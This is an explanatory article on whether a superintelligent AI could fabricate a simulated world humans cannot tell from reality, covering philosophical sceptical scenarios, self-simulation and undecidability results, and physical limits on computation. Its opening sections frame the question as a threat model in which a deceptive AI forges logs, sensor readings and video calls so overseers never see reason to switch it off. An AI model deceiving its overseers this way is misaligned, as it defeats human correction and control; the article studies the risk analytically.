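# Could a superintelligent AI fabricate a simulated environment that humans cannot tell from reality?

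## What would a convincing simulated environment have to do?

A simulated environment is a world that a computer calculates and presents to someone's senses in place of the real one. Flight simulators and video games are modest examples, and their users know they are simulations. Suppose instead that a person wakes in what looks like their own flat and has no idea that anything is wrong. The ceiling has its familiar crack, the kettle is cold until they switch it on, and traffic passes under the window, but none of it is real. An AI system calculates every sight, sound and touch, and adjusts them to whatever the person does. It must have a drawer's contents ready if they open it, and supply their sister's voice and her memory of last Sunday if they phone her.

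The simulator is the AI that computes the fabricated environment, and the observer is the person it has to convince. Discussions of the problem usually assume that the simulator is a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

The question belongs to the study of catastrophic risk because people control a dangerous machine by noticing what it does and then correcting it or switching it off. They rely on logs, camera images, instrument readings and colleagues' reports. If an AI system could forge all of these, its overseers would still have an off switch but would see no reason to use it. In *Illusory world skepticism*, the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a false world run by a deceptive superintelligence a "serious epistemic threat", meaning a possibility that nobody can dismiss as far-fetched.

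### From the demon to the computer

The problem is much older than computers. In his *Meditations on First Philosophy* of 1641, René Descartes looked for a belief he could not doubt, and gave up his other beliefs in stages. He first doubted his senses, because they mislead people about small and distant things. He then noted that dreams can be so lifelike that he found no certain sign to tell them from waking. Two and three still make five in a dream, so to doubt arithmetic he had to imagine a deceiver with power over his mind. He considered God and then, since God is supposed to be good, a malicious demon who presents the sky, the earth, colours, sounds and Descartes's own hands as illusions. He could still be certain that he existed, because a demon cannot deceive someone who does not exist.

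Descartes's demon has no mechanism and no limits, so we cannot ask what it would find difficult. Later philosophers described deceptions that use physical equipment. In Daniel Dennett's version, quoted by Lancaster University, evil scientists remove a sleeper's brain, keep it alive in a vat and trick it into believing that it still walks about in a body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* connects the idea to the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which a malignant AI keeps the human race in vats and feeds it a virtual reality. Philosophers mostly use such stories to ask whether anyone knows anything about the outside world. If the deceiver is a computer, there is also the engineering question of what it would have to calculate and how fast.

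The demon both falsified the world and tampered with its victim's reasoning, and a modern account has to distinguish the two. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) treats such tampering as mind control and sets it aside as a separate problem, because a deceiver could do it without a simulation.

### Four tasks that people call "simulating reality"

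The most demanding task is a perfect copy of the universe, which requires computing the complete physical state of everything and how it changes. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives a formal definition, in which one universe simulates another if, for every starting state of the second and every length of time, a computer in the first can calculate the exact state the second would reach. The simulator controls everything in such a copy, including the minds, but it can't leave out what those minds don't observe, because even one misplaced atom in an empty galaxy would make the copy imperfect. To reproduce our universe's actual history, the simulator would also need to know the exact state our universe started in.

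A world for simulated observers takes less work to build. The simulator computes a simulated observer's own mind, whereas it feeds false input to a living person. Chalmers calls the first kind of observer a "pure sim" and the second a "biosim" in *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his 2022 book *Reality+*. To simulate a world for pure sims, the simulator must compute their minds and only as much of their surroundings as it takes to keep them from noticing a fault.

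A superintelligent AI would have almost total control over simulated humans, because their memories would be data in its own storage. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that a computer can halt an AI, copy it together with its memories, and restore it from a backup. The same could be done to a simulated human. Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, notes that if a simulated person spots an error, the simulation's director can edit the person's brain state, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene without the error. *Distinguishing test from training* applies the same idea to humans who want to fool an AI, who could in principle intercept each check it makes on its surroundings, fake the result and insert memories.

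Simulated observers also cannot tell how long their world takes to compute. Wolpert's definition puts no limit on computing time, so a simulated second could take a year. The observers do not experience the delay, because their minds stop whenever their world does. If the person in the flat were a simulated observer who found nothing behind a cupboard door, the simulator could stop, fill the cupboard and resume from the moment before the door opened.

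None of this works on a living person. Full sensory replacement leaves the biological brain as it is, while the simulator supplies all its input and reads every movement it commands. The simulator needs far less computation because it no longer has to compute a mind, but it controls only the input. The brain runs at its own speed, so the simulator has to deliver each image on time. Once the person has seen the empty cupboard, the simulator can neither rewind them nor edit the memory like a file. At best it could attack the brain directly, which is mind control again, and Chalmers remarks that code may be easier to manipulate than brains. The false flat also has to agree with the person's decades of memories from the real world.

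The simulator would also have to deliver sensations to the brain. Chalmers discusses an objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that wires to a brain could reproduce the experience of a hot shower or a skateboard crash. The brain itself might have to grow warm and jolt about, or it might only need to represent warmth and motion. Chalmers suspects that an advanced simulator would have several ways around the problem, but he grants that the questions are not trivial.

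The ranking of these two middle tasks is therefore less certain than the rest of the order. Simulated observers require more computation, since the simulator must run their minds as well as their world. They are also harder to create for now, because engineers can already connect people to simulations, if crudely, but nobody can yet simulate a person. According to the excerpt in Nautilus, however, the balance should eventually shift toward simulated observers, because living brains are in limited supply and awkward to connect, while a pure simulation needs only the right program.

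Partial fabrication is by far the least demanding task. The simulator falsifies some of what people see, such as a video call or a sensor reading, and leaves everything else real. It may have to compute only a face and a voice for ten minutes, or a column of plausible temperatures. But this gives the simulator little control, because anything it leaves real can contradict the forgery, as when the real colleague walks into the room during a faked video call.

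### Perfect and convincing

Physicist David Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) defines "perfect simulation" precisely. A machine perfectly simulates a physical system if some program makes the two indistinguishable in every possible experiment, meaning that when both are prepared and measured in corresponding ways, every result has the same probability. The simulation need not repeat a particular run of chance events. For example, a simulated lump of uranium must follow the same decay law as a real lump, but the same atoms need not decay at the same instants.

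A convincing simulation is one that a given observer cannot tell from reality with the tests available to them. Deutsch's definition, by contrast, does not refer to an observer, and it includes experiments that nobody will ever have the money, instruments or lifespan to carry out.

A little notation shows how the two are related. Let E be the set of all physically possible experiments, and let T be the tests that one observer can run. Suppose that each test t ends in a verdict, "real" or "fake". Write p(t) for the chance of the verdict "real" when the observer is in the real world, and q(t) for the chance of the same verdict inside the simulation. Then:

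- the simulation is perfect only if p(t) = q(t) for every t in E;
- it is convincing, to within a small margin ε, if |p(t) − q(t)| ≤ ε for every t in T.

Since T is part of E, a perfect simulation convinces every observer. But a simulation may completely convince one observer and still be inaccurate about everything outside that observer's T.

A claim that a simulation is convincing must therefore specify for whom and for how long. The false flat might fool its owner for five minutes while the owner is sleepy, then fail within the hour once the owner is fully awake. It might fool the owner for a month but fail at once with the electrician who wired the building. T includes memory, tools, patience and friends to compare notes with. T can also grow. In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers gives the example of a simulated Moon whose far side can stay rough until spacecraft are able to photograph it.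 The excerpt also describes a failure in the film *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999). The simulators built only Southern California, which still convinced people who never left home, but a man who ignored the "road closed" signs on his way to Nevada saw the mountains turn into thin green lines.

### What the simulator could bring to the task

Human-level intelligence means ability roughly equal to a capable human's across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ over which human to use as the standard. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* uses a well-educated adult, while Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, use the median person. The usual starting point for superintelligence is Bostrom's definition, which *AI as IA (2025)* quotes: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues define it more concretely,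 as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence.

One such limit might be on what computers can calculate at all. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules and never runs out of memory. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute how any physical system evolves. If it is true, every natural process can be simulated by some program.

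Whether the thesis is true depends largely on what counts as simulating. Deutsch found that, under his own strict definition, a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate any system of classical physics, because such a system has a continuous range of states and the machine accepts only finite strings of symbols. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead and argued that, as far as present knowledge goes, it could perfectly simulate every real, finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes exact simulation from the looser kind used in weather forecasting, where a computer produces an approximate description. How accurate the approximation can be depends on the system, what the modellers know about it and how much computing power they have. Wolpert builds his results on the thesis but does not assume that our universe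 obeys it. Even if it does, the thesis guarantees only that a suitable program exists, and the simulator would still need to find out the starting state and have enough computing power to run the program.

### Two claims that can both be true

Arguments about simulated worlds tend to conflate two claims. The impossibility claim is that no mind, however powerful, could simulate the universe perfectly. The sufficiency claim is that a simulation requiring far less computation could still satisfy human observers. These claims concern different sets of experiments. The impossibility claim is true if every simulation fails at least one experiment in E. The sufficiency claim is true if some feasible simulation passes every experiment in T. Both hold if the experiments that expose the feasible simulation all lie outside T. For example, a simulator may be unable to get the behaviour of some exotic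 nucleus right, but the person in the flat could not detect the error without a particle accelerator.

Bostrom writes that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless radically new physics is discovered, but that realistic human experience requires only that the simulated humans notice no irregularities. Chalmers reaches a similar view about simulating brains. A perfect simulation of a brain would plausibly have to go down to fundamental physics, but a humanlike one would not, because brains are noisy. Any neuron could have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did, and the person would still have behaved like a person.

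So a proof of the impossibility claim would help the person in the flat only if it came with an experiment they could perform. But the sufficiency claim does not follow merely from T being small, since even a small T may contain a test that no simulation that uses little computation can pass. Chalmers thinks a long video call with a friend is such a test, because a low-grade model of the friend would be easy to detect, so the simulator would need something close to a full simulation of that person.

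## Do self-reference and undecidability make a perfect simulation impossible?

The best-known arguments that a perfect simulation is impossible use no physics. They start from the fact that a computer simulating its own universe must also simulate itself. Any AI that people build would be in this position. The arguments would not apply to a simulator in another universe, because it could leave itself out of the copy.

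### A computer that must contain itself

The regress argument has four steps:

1. A perfect simulation of the universe covers everything in the universe, including the computer that runs the simulation.
2. The simulated universe therefore contains a simulated computer, which is also running a simulation of the universe.
3. That simulation contains another computer with another simulation, and so on without end.
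4. A computer of finite speed cannot complete infinitely many simulations, so it never finishes the one it started.

Wolpert describes a variant that concerns power instead of time. The computer is only part of the universe, but it would have to simulate itself and everything else, so it would apparently have to be more powerful than itself. He is suspicious of this reasoning because it resembles an old argument that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself. The mathematician John von Neumann refuted that argument by designing a "universal constructor", a pattern on a grid of cells that builds an identical pattern and survives.

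The diagonal argument can be made with a single question. Suppose a machine contains a perfect simulation of the universe and answers questions by showing "yes" or "no" on a screen. Someone asks it whether its next answer will be "no". "Yes" would be wrong because the answer shown was not "no", and "no" would be wrong because it was. The machine could try to find the answer by simulating itself, but the simulated machine would have to answer the same question and would start its own simulation, and so on, so the screen would stay blank forever. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Logicians call that task the halting problem, and they call a yes-or-no problem "undecidable" if no program solves every case.

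The diagonal argument is sound, but it rules out much less than perfect simulation in general. The regress argument fails, as a very short program shows.

### A program that prints itself

A program that contains a full description of itself would seem to need a description inside the description, and another inside that. These two lines of Python do without the nesting:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
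print(s % s)
```

Running these two lines prints the same two lines, character for character. The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. In a template, `\n` starts a new line and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The program uses the same text as both the template and the filling, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself.

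A program can also do other things with its own text. If the second line becomes `print(len(s % s))` and the template changes to match, the program prints 50, the number of characters in its own code.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this always works. According to his second recursion theorem, if Q is any computable procedure that takes an input x and the text of a program, then there is a program e whose output on x is Q(x, e). In the self-printing example, Q ignores x and returns the text, and in the other example it returns the text's length. The proof shows how to construct e from Q. Wolpert considers von Neumann's proof that his constructor could copy itself essentially the same as Kleene's earlier one.

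### From self-printing to self-simulation

To apply the theorem to physics, Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which is everything else. Let w₀ be the starting state of the environment and n₀ the starting state of the computer's memory, including its program. The laws of physics then define a function g, where g(Δt, w₀, n₀) is the joint state of the environment and computer after time Δt.

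He needs two conditions. The first is his version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a program can calculate g. The second is the reverse, that the universe contains a computer able to run any program. His simulation lemma states that a universe meeting the second condition can simulate any universe that meets the first. This follows because if the laws of the simulated universe are computable, some program calculates them, and the simulating universe has a computer that can run that program.

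The lemma doesn't require the two universes to be different. But to simulate its own universe, a computer needs that universe's starting state, which includes the computer's own memory, already containing the program and its data. The starting memory n must therefore satisfy n = F(n), where F converts a description of the starting state into the memory contents needed to simulate it. Such an n is called a fixed point. There might be no fixed point, or none that a program could find, or one that works for only one environment.

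Kleene's theorem removes the difficulty. For a fixed time Δt, let Q(w₀, n) be g(Δt, w₀, n), the state the whole universe would reach if the computer had started with program n. Since g is computable, the theorem guarantees a program n\* such that running n\* on w₀ gives g(Δt, w₀, n\*). So n\* calculates the complete state of the universe at time Δt, given that the computer in that universe is running n\*. This result, the self-simulation lemma, holds for every Δt. Each Δt needs its own program, but that program works for every starting state of the environment.

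Wolpert gives the example of a laptop whose memory can grow as needed. The owner loads the program, enters the current state of everything outside the laptop, including the owner, then isolates the laptop and runs it. The laptop stops after a finite time, and its memory then contains the joint state of the laptop and the rest of the universe at the chosen moment.

One of his examples, a deliberately lazy program, shows how the regress disappears. The computer copies w₀ into its memory and then only counts steps until Δt. Its own state at Δt is easy to write down because it consists of w₀, the number Δt, a counter that has reached Δt, and a few internal settings. After Δt, the computer calculates what state the environment was in at Δt and adds this to its memory. Its memory now matches the state of the entire universe at Δt, without the computer having had to run a simulation inside a simulation.

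Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, since the computer does not start simulating until Δt has passed. But he shows that the computer can repeat the procedure. It works out the state of the universe at one moment, finishes a little later, then works out the state at that later moment, and so on. This builds up a record of the universe, including the computer itself, that always runs slightly behind. The computer could cheat more crudely by leaving its memory blank until Δt and then copying the environment into it. Wolpert excludes this kind of observation by requiring that the computer be cut off from its environment early on.

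Ordinary simulators, which calculate one moment after another, produce computers within computers. But each inner computer lags behind the one that contains it, so if time advances in steps, only finitely many levels of nesting can occur in a finite period.

A universe that simulates itself loses no computing power from one level to the next, so the self-simulation lemma also undermines a popular objection to the idea that simulated people might run simulations of their own. The objection is that each level must have less computing power than the level above, so the chain must reach a level where nobody can simulate anything.

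### The delay and the assumptions

Wolpert concludes that a computer simulating its own universe, including itself, cannot finish computing the state at time Δt until after Δt, whenever the environment has more than one possible state. If it had finished by Δt, its memory at that moment would contain a complete description of both the environment and the memory itself. The memory would then be a string of symbols that contained all of itself and at least one more symbol, which is impossible. A self-simulating computer can therefore reconstruct its universe's entire past, but it can never learn tomorrow's complete state before tomorrow. Wolpert leaves open how long the delay must be and how it grows with Δt or with the size of the environment.

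The lemma also depends on some strong assumptions:

- The universe follows deterministic, computable laws and changes in discrete steps.
- The environment has a finite number of possible states.
- The computer's memory can grow by any finite amount, any number of times.
- The computer receives the exact starting state of its whole environment.

The assumption about memory is crucial because a computer with a fixed number of memory states cannot hold a different record for every state of a universe that has more states than it does. In Wolpert's model, the environment stays finite while the memory grows, so the computer may end up larger than everything else in its universe. Whether real physics allows anything similar depends on energy and space.

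Wolpert often uses "universe" to mean a simplified portion of one, and when he sketches how his model could apply to our universe, he considers an isolated region with the quantum detail averaged out. He leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state, would prevent self-simulation at the quantum level. But his proof shows that self-simulation involves no contradiction. That is enough to defeat the regress argument, which was supposed to hold regardless of memory or the laws of physics.

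Rice's theorem limits what anyone can find out in general about universes with computable laws. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as giving an even number for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Since a universe with computable laws behaves like a program, Wolpert infers that no general method can decide whether a given universe can simulate itself or another universe. He also imagines a universe whose simulation of itself is accurate up to some date and wrong afterwards, and writes that we could never be sure that ours is not like this. That claim goes further than the theorem, which only rules out a single method that works for all universes. People who knew the laws of their own universe might still find a proof about that one case.

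### The questions a device cannot answer

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turns the diagonal argument into a theorem about physical devices. He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up in various ways and that then gives a yes-or-no conclusion. Examples include an astronomer with a telescope, a forecasting computer, and an archive that people consult about the past. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

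He proves that every device has some yes-or-no question that it cannot infer. One of his examples is a computer in a deterministic universe of classical physics, where different histories never merge. The computer's screen will show "yes" or "no" at noon. H is the set of all possible states of the universe at midnight that follow from the screen showing "yes" at noon. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at midnight. If the screen shows "yes", the universe will be in H, so the answer is wrong. If the screen shows "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is also wrong. Both answers fail because whether the universe ends up in H depends on what the screen shows at noon.

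More computing power does not help, even if the machine can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Asking the question after midnight, or writing the correct answer into the program beforehand, does not help either. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the present state of the universe completely and could therefore calculate its entire future. Wolpert's result shows that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even without chaos or quantum uncertainty. Laplace could not avoid this result by building a second predictor for the questions that defeat the first, and then an overseer to choose between them. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) treats Laplace and all his predictors as one large device, which has an unanswerable question of its own.

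These limits are compatible with the self-simulation lemma. The self-simulating computer reports the state of the universe at a time before it produced the report, so nothing in the report depends on the report itself. Kleene's theorem also supplies a program that follows the rule "output the opposite of whatever this program outputs", but that program never stops.

Another of Wolpert's theorems shows that if people can set up two devices independently of each other, at most one can infer the other's conclusion. If device A can infer B's conclusion, there is a way to set up A so that its answer always equals B's. If B can infer A's conclusion, there is a way to set up B so that its answer is always the opposite of A's. If both were possible, someone could use both setups at once, and the two answers would have to be equal and opposite, which is a contradiction. The same limit applies to control,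 because controlling a device in Wolpert's sense includes inferring what it will conclude.

This is a weak restriction on a deceptive AI. The theorem allows a superintelligence to predict a person perfectly as long as the person cannot also predict the superintelligence. It also doesn't make any fact unknowable to everyone, since any single quantity can be inferred by some possible device. The questions a device cannot answer are those whose answers depend on its own conclusions. A person creates such a question by hearing a forecast of their next move and then doing the opposite, but a deceiver can avoid this by keeping its forecasts secret.

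### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a simulated universe?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue for the much stronger conclusion that our universe is "definitely not a simulation", no matter who or where the simulator might be.

They begin by supposing that physicists have found the final theory of quantum gravity and written it as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. The theory must be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system cannot prove some true statements in its own language, or its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that it cannot define truth for its own statements. The paper also uses a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.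 It interprets the theorem to mean that every statement above a certain complexity is undecidable within the system.

They then argue that the unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. To account for these facts, they add an external "truth predicate" to the theory, a rule that certifies truths no algorithm can derive, and they hold that this rule operates in nature. A computer can only execute algorithms, so any simulation would leave out whatever the rule contributes.

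Faizal and colleagues cite proofs that certain problems in physics are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine for every quantum system of many particles whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium. They also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths which no formal system can prove. Critics reply that mathematicians can see that a system's Gödel statement is true only if they know the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing this about complicated systems.

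Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that the argument confuses proving things about a process with carrying it out. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Patterns in the game can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A home computer can still run the game, because it only has to count neighbours to work out the next step. It never has to answer the undecidable question, which is about the unlimited future.

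The result about thermal equilibrium fits this description well, since it also concerns what a system will eventually do. Redden argues that to show the universe can't be simulated on a computer, one would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. Computer scientists call the ability to solve such problems hypercomputation, and nobody has found a physical process that has it.

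Redden's objection seems decisive against inferring that what is unprovable cannot be simulated. Faizal and colleagues also introduce a truth predicate that no algorithm can compute and then assert that nature contains it, which assumes what they needed to establish. They misstate Chaitin's theorem as well. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain limit. He did not show that complex statements are undecidable. A system that contains arithmetic can easily prove that n = n, even if n is a random million-digit number.

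*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) makes a better case for applying Gödel's theorem to physics than the common argument, which is that physics uses mathematics and mathematics rests on arithmetic. Critics of that argument reply that physics may need only branches such as geometry, where the theorem does not hold. The paper argues instead that a theory of the whole universe also describes the observers who use it, and so refers to itself in the way Gödel's proof requires. It concludes that a finite "theory of everything" is impossible. If that is right, it limits what physicists can derive from a theory, but a computer could still apply the theory's rules one step at a time.

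Gödel did not believe his results were relevant to quantum physics. *Computational universes*, an earlier and more sceptical paper, repeats the physicist John Wheeler's story that he asked Gödel about a connection between incompleteness and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Gödel threw him out of his office. The paper also points out that researchers had deliberately constructed every physical problem then known to be undecidable. Faizal and colleagues can cite many newer results, but some also concern specially engineered systems.

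The laws of nature may still be uncomputable for some other reason. The physical Church-Turing thesis would then be false, and Wolpert accepts that his simulation lemma would no longer guarantee that a computer could simulate our universe. But Gödel's theorem does not imply that the laws are uncomputable, so physicists would have to discover this by studying nature. Even then, simulation might be possible, because engineers could perhaps build a machine that uses the same uncomputable process.

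Logic rules out a simulator that belongs to the universe it simulates and keeps a complete, up-to-date description of that universe, including its own memory. It also rules out a device that correctly answers every yes-or-no question about its universe, because some of those questions depend on the device's own answers. A perfect simulation is still logically possible if it lags behind what it simulates, runs in a different universe, or covers only things that its output doesn't affect. An AI that fabricates a person's flat doesn't need to describe its own memory in it, so neither limit prevents the fabrication.

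## How much energy and computation would a copy of the world need?

A logically possible simulation may still be physically impossible. A computer needs matter to hold its memory, energy to change that memory, and somewhere to send its waste heat. Physicists have calculated limits for all of these that apply to any machine in our universe, even one that a superintelligence designs.

### Limits on memory, speed and heat

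The Bekenstein bound is the maximum information that a region of given size and energy can hold. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived it from the behaviour of black holes. For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, the maximum number of bits is

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E includes the energy mc² of any mass m in the region. The maximum exists because storing I bits requires 2^I distinguishable physical states, and a region of limited size and energy has a finite number of them. Ordinary objects hold far less information than the bound allows, but black holes reach it.

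Energy also limits speed. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

2E / πħ operations per second.

The physicist Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that parallel processing does not raise this total. If a computer divides its energy among a thousand processors, each runs a thousand times more slowly. The computer must have the energy available but does not have to use it up.

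Erasing information does use up energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the lost difference has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

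An operation that can be undone has no such minimum energy requirement. For example, flipping a bit can be undone by flipping it again. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any computation with only reversible operations. So in principle a computer need not give off any heat, although Lloyd notes that real machines make errors and have to erase them.

### From one kilogram to the universe

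Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but only if all its matter turned into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. This capacity is still only about a hundred-billionth of what the Bekenstein bound allows for the same mass and volume.

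Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop would also have to get rid of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the estimate of the laptop's speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for work done one step at a time. A computer made of ordinary solid matter would be easier to control. If it stored one bit on each atomic nucleus, a kilogram could hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

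Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same method to the observable universe and finds that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Its matter and radiation can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

These figures are the most that a computer made of all the matter in the universe could have achieved. They are also the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's whole history directly. A perfect copy of the universe would therefore use up the entire universe, leaving no matter for the people it was meant to deceive. Wolpert's self-simulating computer avoids this problem because its memory can grow without limit, which real physics does not allow.

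### Three copies of the world

Lloyd's estimates leave open whether a smaller or coarser copy would be feasible. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed for three copies in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). For each copy, he used the Bekenstein bound to find the number of bits, then multiplied by kT ln 2 to get the energy. He set T at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, which keeps the energy per bit very low.

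| What the simulator copies | Finest detail | Information | Energy at kT ln 2 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.5 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

The finest detail in the first two rows is the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect existing theories of space and gravity to stop working. The visible universe contains about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules, and copying it would take about 10³⁰ times more energy than that. Vazza concludes that such a copy is physically impossible.

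The figure for the Earth at full resolution is easy to check:

1. The Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg. Multiplying by c² gives an energy of 5.37 × 10⁴¹ J.
2. Its radius is 6.37 × 10⁶ m. The Bekenstein bound is therefore 2π × (5.37 × 10⁴¹) × (6.37 × 10⁶) / (1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ × 3.00 × 10⁸ × 0.693), which comes to 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits.
3. At 2.7 K, kT ln 2 is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J.
4. Multiplying the last two results gives about 2.5 × 10⁵² J.

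That is 47 billion times the energy in the Earth's own mass. A civilisation would have to convert about 140,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy to obtain it. Vazza also cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store about 10⁴⁷ bits, which is far too few.

For the low-resolution Earth, Vazza asked how coarse the copy could be without contradicting existing measurements. He chose neutrinos over cosmic rays, the most energetic particles ever detected, because neutrinos pass right through the Earth. Cosmic rays test only the atmosphere, so a simulator could model the rest of the planet more coarsely. The most energetic neutrinos detected so far carry about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, and Vazza took that wavelength as the largest grid spacing the simulation could use. He then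 reduced the Earth's 10⁷⁵ bits in proportion to the area of a grid square.

Storing this copy looks almost feasible, since the Sun radiates the required energy in about two minutes. Running it is much harder, because light crosses one grid spacing in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the simulator has to update each bit about 2.4 × 10³¹ times for every simulated second. For this task, Vazza considers the most compact computer that physics might allow, a black hole about three nanometres across with the mass of a large asteroid. Depending on its temperature, it could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second.

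Dividing the number of updates by these speeds gives between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds of computing for each simulated second, or roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza's paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, which is an arithmetic error.) Even at the faster speed, one simulated hour would take nearly five billion years.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Vazza's figures depend on several assumptions, and some of them raise the cost enormously.

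Vazza assumes that the Earth contains as much information as any object of its size and energy could. The real Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Even at a generous hundred bits per atom, recording them all would take 10⁵² bits, about 10²³ times less than his full-resolution figure. Vazza acknowledges that a description can be much shorter than the maximum. In earlier work he found that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe statistically how the large-scale pattern of galaxies evolves. But he argues that an error-free copy at every scale would need far more, and that his totals are unlikely to fall by several orders of magnitude. That is fair for the galaxies, but counting atoms lowers the Earth's total by much more than that.

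An atom-by-atom copy of even something small would still need a very large computer. Suppose a flat with its walls and furniture weighs 50 tonnes, and describing each atom takes a hundred bits. Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter stores one bit per nucleus, so it would have to weigh about 5,000 tonnes just to hold the description.

The energy figures also assume that the computer erases its memory as it goes. Vazza treats kT ln 2 as the cost of encoding a bit, but Landauer's limit applies to erasing one. In a footnote, he mentions reversible computing and argues that erasure is unavoidable, both for error correction and for logical operations such as AND, whose inputs cannot be worked out from its output. Lloyd shows that AND does not require erasure, because a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs can compute it while keeping the original inputs alongside the answer.

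Vazza is right that errors must eventually be erased, which takes energy, but the amount of energy depends on how many errors there are. *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (Cannon, 2025) makes a similar objection and adds that a superintelligence might find better sources of energy, for example by enclosing stars in solar collectors. Better sources would not be enough on their own, because by Vazza's accounting, running the low-resolution Earth in real time takes at least 10⁶⁶ watts, the output of more than 10³⁹ Suns. Only a computer that avoided nearly all erasure could reduce this to an amount a civilisation might supply.

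If erasure were not a problem, energy would no longer rule out running the simulation in real time. The simulation needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations per simulated second, and by the Margolus-Levitin formula, a computer with the mass-energy of about 40 Suns could perform that many in a real second. But it would have to finish each update in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds. Light travels about a hundred-millionth of the width of a proton in that time, so no two components made of atoms could exchange a signal before the next update. This is a stronger reason than the energy requirement to think that nobody could run such a fine grid in real time.

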